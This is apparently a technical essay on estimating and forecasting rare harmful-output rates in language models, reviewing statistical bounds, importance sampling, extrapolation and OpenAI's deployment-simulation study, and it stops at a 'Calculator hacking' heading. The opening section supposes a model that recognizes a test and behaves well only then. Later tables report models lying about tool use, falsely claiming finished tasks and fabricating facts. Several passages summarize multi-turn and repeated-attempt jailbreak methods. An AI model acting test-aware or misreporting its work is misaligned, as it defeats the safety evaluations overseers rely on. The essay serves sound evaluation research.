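Grouping prompts into families doesn't help if something affects the whole test at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unsafe model recognizes the test and behaves perfectly throughout. The model then has at least a 10% chance of a clean result no matter how many prompts the developer uses, so a clean result can never cut the odds that the model is unsafe by more than a factor of ten. Kaur argues more generally that if one hidden decision by the model controls all its answers, the number of prompts no longer determines how much the developer can learn.

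Developers also rely on independence when they multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards. If the assistant fails on 1% of weapons prompts and a filter misses 1% of bad answers, the combined failure rate is 1 in 10,000 only if the two failures are independent. They may not be, because a request in an unusual language or code might defeat both. If the combined rate were 1 in 1,000, a test of 1,000 prompts would still have a 37% chance of finding no violations.

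Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, analysed this mistake in systems where several separately written programs vote on each output. They discuss an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli also explain why testing can't justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. To show that joint failures are rare enough, testers would have to run the combined system for as long as they would without the assumption.

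### What engineers learned about very low rates

Aviation requirements are much stricter than those of any chatbot test. Butler and Finelli considered flight software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy of software that just met this requirement would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

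*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) does similar calculations for self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which again follows from the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. But reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to bound their rate.

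A chat assistant is much easier to test than a plane or a car, because the developer can run thousands of prompts at once. Butler and Finelli recognized this kind of exception. They calculated that the expected test time falls to 16 days for a system that receives one input a month, if testers can check each input in a tenth of a second. They thought few life-critical systems would qualify.

The number of trials is still a problem. Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence that the assistant will average less than one weapons violation a year. At 10,000 requests a day, the violation rate has to be below 1 in 3.65 million, so the test needs about 11 million responses with no violations, which is three years of traffic. At $5 to write and check each prompt and $0.20 for each response, the test would cost about $57 million. A judge that wrongly flags 1.5% of compliant responses would produce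 about 164,000 false alarms for people to read.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, after simulation had made much longer tests possible. They found that longer tests make doubts about the test equipment more important, including doubts about whatever decides if an output is correct, which for a language model is the judge. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

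### Using evidence from before the test

In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini took a Bayesian approach, because it gives a probability for the event that people care about. They found that if an observer starts with no useful knowledge and sees a program run for some period without failing, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run for the same period again. For prompts, a uniform prior gives almost exactly the same result. After $n$ clean responses, the probability that the next $m$ will also be clean is

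$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

After 1,000 clean weapons responses, the probability of getting through one day of 10,000 similar requests without a violation is therefore only 9%.

A developer who starts with strong evidence of safety can justify a lower upper limit on the violation rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using such evidence, partly because supposedly neutral priors give different limits when a test finds no violations. For the weapons category, a uniform prior gives a 95% upper limit of 0.30%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.19% because it puts more weight on rates near zero.

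Cautious bounds can mislead when people use them in later calculations, according to the same paper. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule of three on similar grounds, because its pessimism builds up as analysts combine several bounds. Suppose all 12 of the assistant's categories had been clean. Averaging their separate bounds would give an overall limit of 0.30%, as if every category were close to its worst plausible rate at once. Pooling the 12,000 clean responses would give a limit of 0.025%. A developer deciding about the whole product should use the pooled figure, but it doesn't show that each category's rate is that low.

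Prior evidence can also make a claim look stronger than it is, so a conservative Bayesian analysis asks the developer to commit to as little as possible. Suppose the developer is willing to say only that there is a probability $\theta$ that the weapons rate is negligible, perhaps below one in a million. The analyst then assumes the worst about the remaining probability. To find the highest possible chance that the rate exceeds some limit $v$, the analyst puts all of that remainder just above $v$, where a clean test is most likely. After $n$ clean responses, the chance is at most about

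$$\frac{(1-\theta)(1-v)^n}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-v)^n}.$$

With $\theta$ at 90%, 1,000 clean responses lower the upper bound on the chance that the rate exceeds 0.1% from 10% to 3.9%. With $\theta$ at 50%, the bound falls from 50% to 27%. The improvement is useful, but the bound still depends heavily on $\theta$.

In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini recommended a related idea, the "probability of perfection", arguing that good engineering practice is evidence that a program has no faults rather than evidence that it fails at some particular low rate. A small program might be perfect, but a chat model that draws its words at random almost always has some chance of a bad answer, so it is more realistic to claim that this chance is "negligible".

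The developer still has to justify $\theta$, possibly by citing past successes with the same training method. If a method has succeeded in all $k$ of its previous uses, and the observer began with no opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of success next time at $(k+1)/(k+2)$, which reaches 90% after eight successes. But a success means that the model had a negligible rate, which is as hard to verify for earlier models as for the current one. The new model also has to be similar enough to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software.

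### Certificates for conversations

Some researchers present their bounds as certificates, which are statistical guarantees about a rate under stated assumptions and for a stated distribution. The 0.30% bound is a simple example, and some more elaborate certificates use the same binomial calculation.

*How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents C3LLM, a system for certifying the risk of catastrophic answers in conversations. According to a summary with the same title by members of the team, the researchers arrange prompts in a graph and connect those with related meanings. A path through the graph represents a conversation in which a user moves from one question to a related one.

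They draw prompts from this graph in three main ways, which represent attackers of increasing skill. The simplest chooses prompts independently. Another follows connected prompts, so that the conversation develops naturally. The most advanced adapts during the conversation, moving towards a question meant to produce a harmful answer. A ChatGPT-based judge labels the responses, and the researchers calculate Clopper–Pearson bounds on the probability of a catastrophic response.

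The highest certified lower bound was over 70%, for the open model DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime. This means that, at the chosen confidence level, more than 70% of conversations drawn from that distribution would produce an answer that the judge classifies as catastrophic. Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier did better than the other models tested. According to the summary, much of Nova Premier's result was due to its built-in guardrails.

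The 70% bound is strong evidence that DeepSeek-R1 is easy to misuse, but it doesn't measure how often real conversations go wrong, because the test conversations weren't drawn from actual traffic. The bound also includes any false alarms by the judge, so the true rate could be below 70%. An upper bound for a safer model would cover only conversations that the graph can generate, on the subjects the researchers chose, so a user could still reach a harmful answer by a route that isn't in the graph.

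A safety guarantee for single turns can be extended to whole conversations, but it weakens as they get longer. If every turn has at least a 99.7% chance of being safe, whatever came before it, a conversation of 20 turns has at least a 94% chance of being safe throughout, and one of 100 turns has at least a 74% chance. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) proposes improving on this guarantee by dividing conversations into types and bounding the risk within each type and in the moves between them. In tests on six models, the observed safety was higher than the certified minimum. The invented assistant's test can't establish the 99.7% minimum for every turn, because its bound is an average over opening prompts and the calculation needs one that holds after any possible conversation.

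### Certificates for a single prompt

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) certify only the elicitation probability of one fixed prompt. They calculate an upper bound by sampling responses and using the Clopper–Pearson method. Their new contribution is a lower bound with no sampling error.

Multiplying the model's probabilities for the successive fragments of a response gives the exact probability of that response. Adding up the probabilities of the different harmful responses that researchers find gives a lower bound on the probability of all harmful responses together, and this bound rises as they find more.

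There are far too many possible responses to check, so the researchers search where harmful ones seem most likely. They compare the model's internal activity on examples of harmful and harmless responses, and use the difference to choose which partial responses to extend. If this guide is poor, the search finds fewer harmful responses and the bound is lower, but the bound remains valid.

The table shows the results at a temperature of 1.0, with the model choosing from the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Both methods were limited to 1,000 generated tokens, and sampling produced no harmful responses to any of the four prompts.

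| Model and request | Exact lower bound | 95% upper limit from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4: ingredients of an explosive, for an authorized person | 3 in 100 trillion | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B: ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb | 4 in 10 million | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B: software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | 4 in 100 million | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B: ways to rob a bank | 2 in 100 million | 12% |

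The gaps are large, and for the bomb request the true probability could be anywhere from about 1 in 2.5 million to 1 in 19. More sampling would lower the upper limit, but only in inverse proportion to the number of samples (the rule of three), and the limit would still hold only at a chosen confidence level.

The exact lower bound proves that a harmful response is possible, from which Nazeri and colleagues conclude that the model can't be certified as safe. Requiring harmful responses to be impossible is too strict to be useful for a release decision. If Phi-4's probability of a harmful response equaled its lower bound, and users sent the same prompt 10,000 times a day, the first harmful response would take about nine million years on average. But the true probability may be much higher, and the upper limit of 28% is too high to be reassuring.

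"Harmful" also has a narrow meaning in these experiments. For both explosives prompts, a response counted as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names. A vague remark that mentioned one of them could therefore be a violation, while detailed instructions that avoided all three would not. The mathematics guarantees the bound for whatever rule the researchers choose, but only at the stated settings and for the exact wording of the prompt, so the certificate doesn't cover a reworded question.

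## Estimating rates too small to observe directly

A clean test puts an upper limit on a rare violation rate, but the developer may want an estimate of the rate itself. Direct counting quickly becomes expensive. If the true rate is $p$ and the test has $n$ independent responses, the standard error as a share of the rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

Since $np$ is the expected number of violations, getting the standard error down to 10% of the rate takes about 100 violations. To find that many, the developer needs about a million responses if the rate is 1 in 10,000, and about a billion if it is 1 in 10 million.

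Several newer methods need far fewer samples because they rely on assumptions about responses or prompts that the developer has not seen. A wrong assumption can badly distort the estimate without leaving any sign in the data.

### Sampling from an altered model

In importance sampling, the developer builds a version of the model that misbehaves much more often, samples from that version, and then corrects for the alteration. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use this to estimate the elicitation probability of a single prompt. Write $M(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the original model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $A(y \mid x)$ for the same probability in the altered model. After drawing $k$ responses from the altered model, the developer calculates

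$$\hat e(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{M(y_i \mid x)}{A(y_i \mid x)}\, h(x,y_i).$$

Each response is weighted by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered model. If the altered model is 2,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular violating response, that response counts as 1/2,000 of a violation. The developer can calculate both probabilities exactly, fragment by fragment.

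Suppose the original model violates the policy in 1 response out of 10,000 and the altered model in 1 out of 5, and the alteration makes every violating response 2,000 times as likely. A sample of 500 responses from the altered model will contain about 100 violations, each with a weight of 1/2,000. The estimate is

$$\frac{100 \times 1/2{,}000}{500} = 0.0001,$$

with a standard error of about 9%. Direct sampling would need 1.25 million responses to do as well. Real alterations make some violations much more likely than others, so the weights vary and the saving is smaller.

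The formula also requires that the altered model can produce every violating response that the original can. Suppose violations come in two equally common kinds, and the altered model produces one kind 20% of the time and the other never. The developer still finds about 100 violations in 500 responses, but their weights are now 1/4,000, so the estimate is 0.00005. The standard error is still 9% of the estimate, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.00004 to 0.00006. The true rate is twice the estimate, well outside this interval, but the developer can't tell that from the sample.

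Angell and colleagues guard against this by blending some of the original model's probabilities into the altered model at each step, so that every response remains possible. The estimate is then correct on average, but a single test can be far off. If the blended model produces the missing kind of violation once in a million responses, then out of 2,000 tests with 500 responses each, about 1,999 will contain no such violation and will give an estimate of half the true rate. The remaining test will contain one, with a weight of 50, which raises its estimate to about 10%. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage.

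Angell and colleagues adjust the model's internal activity so that it refuses less often. A stronger adjustment produces more violations, but more of them are responses that the original model would hardly ever write, and the weights become more uneven. The researchers therefore try a range of settings on a tenth of the requests, pick the one that should give the most precise estimates, and use it for all the requests.

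### What repeated sampling found

To see how common rare violations are, Angell and colleagues first sampled five open models directly. They sent each model 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak, collecting 10,000 responses per request at temperature 1 and one at temperature 0.

| Model | Requests with a violation in the single response | Requests with at least one violation in 10,000 responses |
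|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge labelled the responses, so false alarms may have raised the figures for 10,000 responses, as they can in any best-of-many test. A judge that wrongly labelled 1 response in 10,000 as compliant would flag at least one response for 63% of requests, even if the model never complied. The low figure for Olmo is some reassurance, because if the judge's mistakes were spread evenly over requests, it can't have wrongly flagged more than about 2 in 100,000 of that model's responses. The judge may have made more mistakes on the other models.

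Angell and colleagues then compared importance sampling with the direct estimates. The two mostly agreed, and importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The researchers report that 500 responses are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also estimated how often Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B flattered users or made up facts in answer to harmless questions. The number of responses needed fell most where the behaviour was rarest.

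The comparison is weaker evidence at the lowest rates. If a prompt's true elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, a direct sample of 10,000 responses contains one violation on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. Angell and colleagues left out prompts whose samples contained no violations, which makes the remaining direct estimates too high on average. At 1 in 1,000, the direct sample contains about ten violations and is a much better check.

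Importance sampling also made it practical to test many wordings of each request. Another model wrote 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, none meant to trick the tested model. Some changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion for the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 for the worst rewording. The lower estimate may be too low, because the method would give a similar figure if the altered model had produced only very unlikely violations and missed likelier ones. But direct sampling confirmed that wording can have a large effect. On a subset of 100 requests, with 100 responses to each, Llama 3.1 8B produced at least one violation for 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst rewordings.

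### Other ways to reach rare responses

Angell and colleagues' method needs access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor can't use it on a model that runs only on a company's servers. It also needs examples of the violation, which may be hard to find if the violation is very rare. Yang and colleagues remove the need for examples by training the altered model on a substitute signal. They tested their method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion, using two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2. For one family of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included.

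To know the true probabilities, Yang and colleagues had to use artificial events, such as whether certain words appeared in the output. Harmful advice can take many more forms, so under-coverage may be a bigger problem for it. The estimates were also only modestly precise. With 128 samples per estimate, those for GPT-2 on events rarer than 1 in 10 million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of repeated runs.

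In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the unaltered model. They start many responses at once and pause at intervals to sort the unfinished ones into groups by how likely they seem to end in a violation. They copy the likelier ones, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights so that each group keeps its total weight.

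Suppose the developer starts 1,000 responses, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and one of them begins to comply with a harmful request. The developer replaces it with 100 copies, each with a weight of 1/100,000, and lets the model finish each copy separately. If ten copies end in violations and none of the other responses do, the estimated probability of a violation is 10/100,000, or 1 in 10,000.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the developer sorts the responses, although poor sorting makes it less precise. The developer can also reuse the same responses if the definition of a violation changes, whereas an altered model built for the old definition might rarely produce violations under the new one. The method can still miss a violation if none of the unfinished responses has started towards it.

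### Extrapolating to the worst prompt

A deployed assistant receives far more prompts than any test contains, and a few of them may be much more likely to elicit a violation than anything the developer tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how high the largest of these probabilities will be. They measure the probability that each test prompt elicits a violation and sort the prompts from highest to lowest.

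Let $Q(n)$ be the threshold that only one prompt in $n$ reaches, so that $Q(100)$ marks off the top 1%. The worst of $n$ new prompts should have an elicitation probability somewhere near $Q(n)$. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large $n$,

$$\ln\bigl(-\ln Q(n)\bigr) = c - b\,\ln n,$$

where $b$ and $c$ are constants. They fit this straight line to the ten highest test results and extend it to the number of prompts expected in use.

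For example, suppose the top 1% threshold is $10^{-6}$ and the top 0.1% threshold is $10^{-4}$. Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 then reduces the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. On the fitted line, it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase, to 2.67 at 10,000 prompts and 1.78 at 100,000. The forecast failure rate for the worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore $10^{-1.78}$, or about 1.7%, even though the worst prompt in a test of 1,000 would have failed only about once in 10,000 tries.

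Small changes in the test results can change the forecast a lot. If the top 1% threshold were ten times higher, the line would be flatter and the forecast would fall to 0.3%. If it were ten times lower, the forecast would rise to 4.9%. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that relying on ten prompts makes the method sensitive to which prompts are in the test.

Jones and colleagues base the straight line on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three known distributions. A straight line is right for one of them, the Gumbel distribution. They give a plausible reason to expect a Gumbel distribution here, by analogy with how language models improve during training, but they don't prove that it applies.

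Their main experiment tested four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 generated prompts for each topic. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to all the test prompts, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250.

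The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous error because it could lead a developer to release a model that needs more work.

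To save compute, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one exact sentence containing dangerous information. This understates the chance of a harmful response, because the model could convey the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, they sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly and checked whether a key word appeared anywhere in the answer. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, but they covered at most 10,000 prompts. When no test prompt had more than a 50% chance of eliciting the output being tested for but a later prompt did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

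None of the experiments extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, and a forecast for a billion prompts would require extrapolating much further. Jones and colleagues also assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

Angell and colleagues suggest replacing the exact-sentence measure with their own estimates. They used 30% of their reworded requests to accurately predict the worst elicitation probabilities among the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both parts, which makes the task easier than predicting the response to new requests.

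*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead uses the forecasting method during training, so that a small sample of tasks gives a better forecast of how badly the agents will fail on a much larger one.

### Forecasting repeated attempts

An attacker can also send the same request many times. The developer may want to estimate what share of harmful requests would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts, without making 1,000 attempts at each. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called SABER.

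SABER gives each request its own chance of success and assumes that these chances follow a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, as in the beta-binomial model for families of prompts. The expected share of requests with at least one success in $N$ attempts is then

$$S_N = 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

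where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The approximation works well for large $N$.

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 5$, a single attempt succeeds on average 9% of the time, and about 79% of requests succeed at least once in 100 attempts. If every request had the same 9% chance, over 99.9% would. The difference comes from requests with very low chances of success, which can fail hundreds of times in a row. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how quickly the share of requests that have never succeeded falls as attempts increase. At $\alpha = 0.5$, halving that share takes four times as many attempts, and it takes about 1,900 attempts for 95% of requests to succeed at least once.

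To use SABER, the developer makes $n$ attempts at each request, estimates $\alpha$ from how the successes are spread, and scales up the observed share $S_n$:

$$\hat S_N = 1 - (1-S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}.$$

In the example, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 cuts the share of requests with no successful attempt from 21% to about 7%. The invented assistant's test can't be used to estimate $\alpha$ because it has only one response per prompt. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, Feng and colleagues got the most precise estimate of $\alpha$ from about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests.

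Tests of SABER covered 159 harmful requests, three attack methods, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. SABER used 100 attempts per request to forecast the success rate after 1,000. Its forecasts differed by an average of 1.66 percentage points from rates calculated from 10,000 attempts per request. A simpler method, which assumed that each request's observed success rate was its true one, was off by 12.04 points. That method assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, so it misses requests that would succeed on the 300th.

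SABER's remaining errors tend to make models look safer than they are, with nine of its 12 forecasts too low, the worst by six points. The beta distribution passed a statistical check in nine of the 12 cases, but long-range forecasts depend mostly on requests with success rates near zero, and 100 attempts give very little information about those rates.

Some requests may also be impossible to break, perhaps because a filter always blocks them. The basic formula's forecast eventually rises to 100%, which would be too high if a tenth of requests were unbreakable. Feng and colleagues describe an extension that levels off at 90% in that case, but the developer would have to estimate the unbreakable share. After 100 failed attempts, an unbreakable request looks the same as one that succeeds once in 100,000 tries.

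Their results also show why a single-attempt rate can be misleading. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the 15th.

### Predicting the time to the first violation

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) predicts how many responses to a prompt a model will generate, up to and including the first unsafe one. If the developer stops after 500 safe responses, they know only that the number is more than 500. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and the paper adapts the statistical methods developed for such trials.

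One method trains a model to predict, from the text of a prompt, a lower bound on the number of tries before the first unsafe response. The predictions are then calibrated on other prompts so that the bound holds for about 90% of new ones. The bound is deliberately cautious. If a prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of eliciting an unsafe response on each try, the first one takes 10,000 tries on average, but an ideal 90% bound would be only about 1,050.

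In a test on Llama 3.2 1B, with about 30 million responses to prompts from a collection of sentence beginnings, the bounds held close to 90% of the time. After calibration, the developer can get a bound for a new prompt without sampling any responses to it. But the 90% applies to prompts as a whole, so if the developer picks out the prompts with the highest bounds and treats them as safe, many more than 10% of those bounds could be wrong. The guarantee also requires new prompts to come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, and it relies on an automated classifier's definition of "unsafe".

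### Judge errors at very low rates

The rarer violations are, the more the judge's false alarms outnumber its correct flags. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the invented assistant's judge would raise more than 150 false alarms for every violation it catches. Even a judge that wrongly flagged only 1 compliant response in 10,000 would make the measured rate roughly double the true rate. The developer could subtract the false alarms with the Rogan–Gladen correction, but would need about a million human labels to estimate that judge's false-alarm rate precisely enough to get within 10% of the true violation rate.

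False alarms can also make a forecast too low. In the extrapolation example, the two thresholds were one in a million and one in 10,000. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 response in 1,000 on every prompt, both thresholds would appear to be about 0.1%. The fitted line would be almost flat, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts would be 0.13% instead of 1.7%.

When an attack is attempted repeatedly, the choice of judge can matter more than the forecasting method. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate after 1,000 attempts was 97.6% according to one of Feng and colleagues' two judges and 88.0% according to the other. That gap is almost six times SABER's average forecasting error.

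Importance sampling is especially sensitive to false alarms, which are compliant responses wrongly flagged as violations. In the first example, each true violation had a weight of 1/2,000, while compliant responses had an average weight of 1.25 because the altered model produces them less often than the original does. One false alarm would therefore count as much as 2,500 true violations and raise the estimate from 0.01% to 0.26%.

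But importance sampling also leaves people much less to read. The hypothetical judge would flag about 100 of the 500 responses, few enough for reviewers to check them all, while a direct sample of a million responses would produce about 15,000 flags. Reviewing the flagged responses would not find violations that the judge missed. If the judge misses a tenth of violations at random, the estimate will be about 10% too low. If it entirely misses one of two equally common kinds of violation, the estimate will be half the true rate, just as if the altered model had never produced that kind.

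## Predicting behaviour in deployment from test results

Importance sampling and extrapolation can estimate very low violation rates, but only for prompts like those in the test. To predict how often the assistant will break its policy in use, the developer needs the violation rate under the deployment distribution $P$. Finding no violations on prompts from the test distribution $Q$ puts no upper limit on that rate. The model in Kaur's example misbehaves only on one group of prompts. If $Q$ produced that group once in a million draws, the model would almost certainly pass a test of 12,000 prompts, even if the group made up nearly all of real use.

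### Reweighting the results

With a strong enough linking assumption about how $P$ and $Q$ are related, the developer can convert one rate into the other. Suppose each prompt $x$ has the same elicitation probability $e(x)$ in use as in the test, and the developer knows how common every prompt is under both distributions. The violation rate in use is then

$$V_P = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,e(x)\right].$$

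A prompt three times as common in use as in the test gets three times the weight. Nobody knows the probability of every possible prompt, so in practice developers reweight whole categories by their share of traffic. This adds the assumption that a category's test prompts are, on average, as likely to elicit violations as the real ones. If the test's weapons prompts are blunt requests but real users mostly claim to be writing a novel, the test's violation rate for weapons won't predict the rate in deployment.

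Reweighting also reduces precision. If one category made up half of all harmful requests and the other 11 shared the rest equally, then, assuming similar rates in every category, the invented test's 12,000 responses would give an estimate only as precise as one from about 3,700 responses drawn in those proportions.

A developer who doesn't know the exact weights can still bound the violation rate in use by finding an upper limit on the weights. If no kind of prompt is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the violation rate in use is at most ten times the test rate.

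The formula fails for prompts that $Q$ never produces. Suppose the developer broadens the suite until it covers 98% of traffic, and finds that the violation rate there is at most 0.3%. The other 2% of messages are in languages that the suite leaves out. With no evidence about them, the developer has to allow for a violation every time, so the upper bound for all traffic is

$$0.98 \times 0.3\% + 0.02 \times 100\% \approx 2.3\%.$$

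A million more prompts in the tested languages couldn't bring this bound below 2%. But if 300 randomly drawn messages in the other languages produced no harmful responses, the upper bound on the rate in those languages would be about 1%, and the overall bound would fall to about 0.3%.

The original suite covers far less than 98% of traffic, because it contains only harmful requests and most real messages are harmless. Developers usually assume that an assistant hardly ever breaks its policy on harmless requests. That is plausible, but the suite can't confirm it.

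### How far public suites are from real queries

Kaur compared two public suites of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One measure of similarity compared the words in each prompt, and the other used a neural network to compare meanings. Higher scores mean greater similarity. Prompts within a suite scored 0.18 and 0.19 against each other on the two measures, but only 0.057 and 0.055 against the real queries. The two suites also differed from each other about as much as they differed from the real queries, so running both does not replace sampling ordinary traffic.

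These distances describe text, and the developer can't convert them into a difference in violation rates. They also provide no information about attackers, because the LMSYS queries are a sample of ordinary use. A suite could be far from ordinary queries and close to real attacks, as its designers intend. To check whether one is, researchers would need a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none, and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the existing suites.

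### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has a product can take its test prompts from real traffic. OpenAI calls its version of this deployment simulation, and published a study of it in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
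2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit of the responses to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each item, and measure how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, use the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

This method still assumes that people will send the new model much the same messages as they sent the old one, but this is a milder linking assumption.

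The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four reasoning models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, API traffic and chats with attached files, so the results may not hold for those. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and nine concern conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The graders were language models.

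The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the most convincing part of the study, because the researchers froze them before seeing the outcomes. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026. After GPT-5.4 came out, they improved the simulation and registered a revised set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

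Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One used OpenAI's regular "Challenging Prompts" test, which consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In the 13 cases where a content category's real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, it got the direction right 12 times (92%), and Challenging Prompts seven times (54%). Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7.

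The table shows six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

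The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose.

Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, and the planned statistical test gave no evidence of an advantage (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, the developer can't tell before release which categories will change, and a no-change forecast is bound to do badly in categories chosen because their rates changed.

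Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, across three releases. This is less impressive than it sounds because misbehaviour that is common in one model tends to be common in the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation with actual rates of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates. Unlike a no-change forecast, however, the simulation can give the developer advance notice that a type of misbehaviour will become more common.

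An accurate forecast doesn't show that the rates are right, since the same graders measured both the forecast and the outcome. If a grader wrongly flags 10 compliant responses in every 100,000, both figures include those false alarms and will agree more closely because of them. Many of the tracked rates are only about 10 in 100,000.

### Calculator hacking

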